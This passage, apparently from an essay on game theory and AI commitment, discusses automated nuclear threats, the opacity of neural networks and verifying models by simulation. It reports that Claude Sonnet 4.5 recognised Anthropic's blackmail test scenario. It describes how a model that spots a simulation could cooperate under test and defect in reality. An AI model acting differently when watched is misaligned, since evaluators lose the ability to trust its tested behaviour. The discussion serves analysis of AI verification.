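| Opposition to crossing it (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The politicians didn't find the automated threat significantly more believable than the other explicit threat, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but if automation works by keeping a leader from backing out of a threat, it should have done more than barely raise the politicians' estimates of the danger.

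The experiments also skipped the hardest step for a real government, which is verifying that the automated system exists and is switched on. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed both. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that this would be extremely difficult. States are unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. They also have a reason to bluff about having such a system. A country that was only somewhat worried might still back down, as Smith did over the briefcase.

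### Can anyone read a neural network?

The programs in Tennenholtz's theory are a few lines long. The code that runs a language model can also be fairly short, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set by training. Hadfield and Koh note that the workings of these networks are still largely mysterious, so an opponent can't learn what the model will do just by having access to the numbers. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, such as that a slight change to a picture won't change its label, but they are a long way from proving that a large language model will keep a promise.

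The crudest version of program equilibrium may be the easiest to use with neural networks, because a computer can check that two models have identical weights without anyone having to understand how either model works. The check would also have to cover the models' instructions and tools, since the same model can behave very differently when its instructions change. Each side would still need assurance that the model it inspected was the one making the decisions.

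Simulation doesn't require understanding the network either, but it only works if the model behaves in the simulation as it would in the real game. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, too often recognised Anthropic's blackmail scenario as a test. A model that can recognise a simulation could cooperate in it and then defect in the real game.

A more practical option is to have a language model write a short program and let the program play, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did. The opponent can then read the program without understanding the model. But this commits the model only if it can't later replace the program or get around it.

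A player can also lose a great deal by letting others inspect it. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has a copy of the responder. He can offer the copy one coin, reset it, offer two, and continue until he finds the smallest offer it will accept. A human responder can keep that number secret. But a copy that can't tell a test from the real game has a reason to refuse low offers even if it feels no anger, since it loses nothing by refusing during a test and may raise the real offer.

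KataGo's opponents had a similar advantage. The attacking program could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo any number of times until it found the trap, whereas a human professional would probably have noticed after a few losses that something was wrong.
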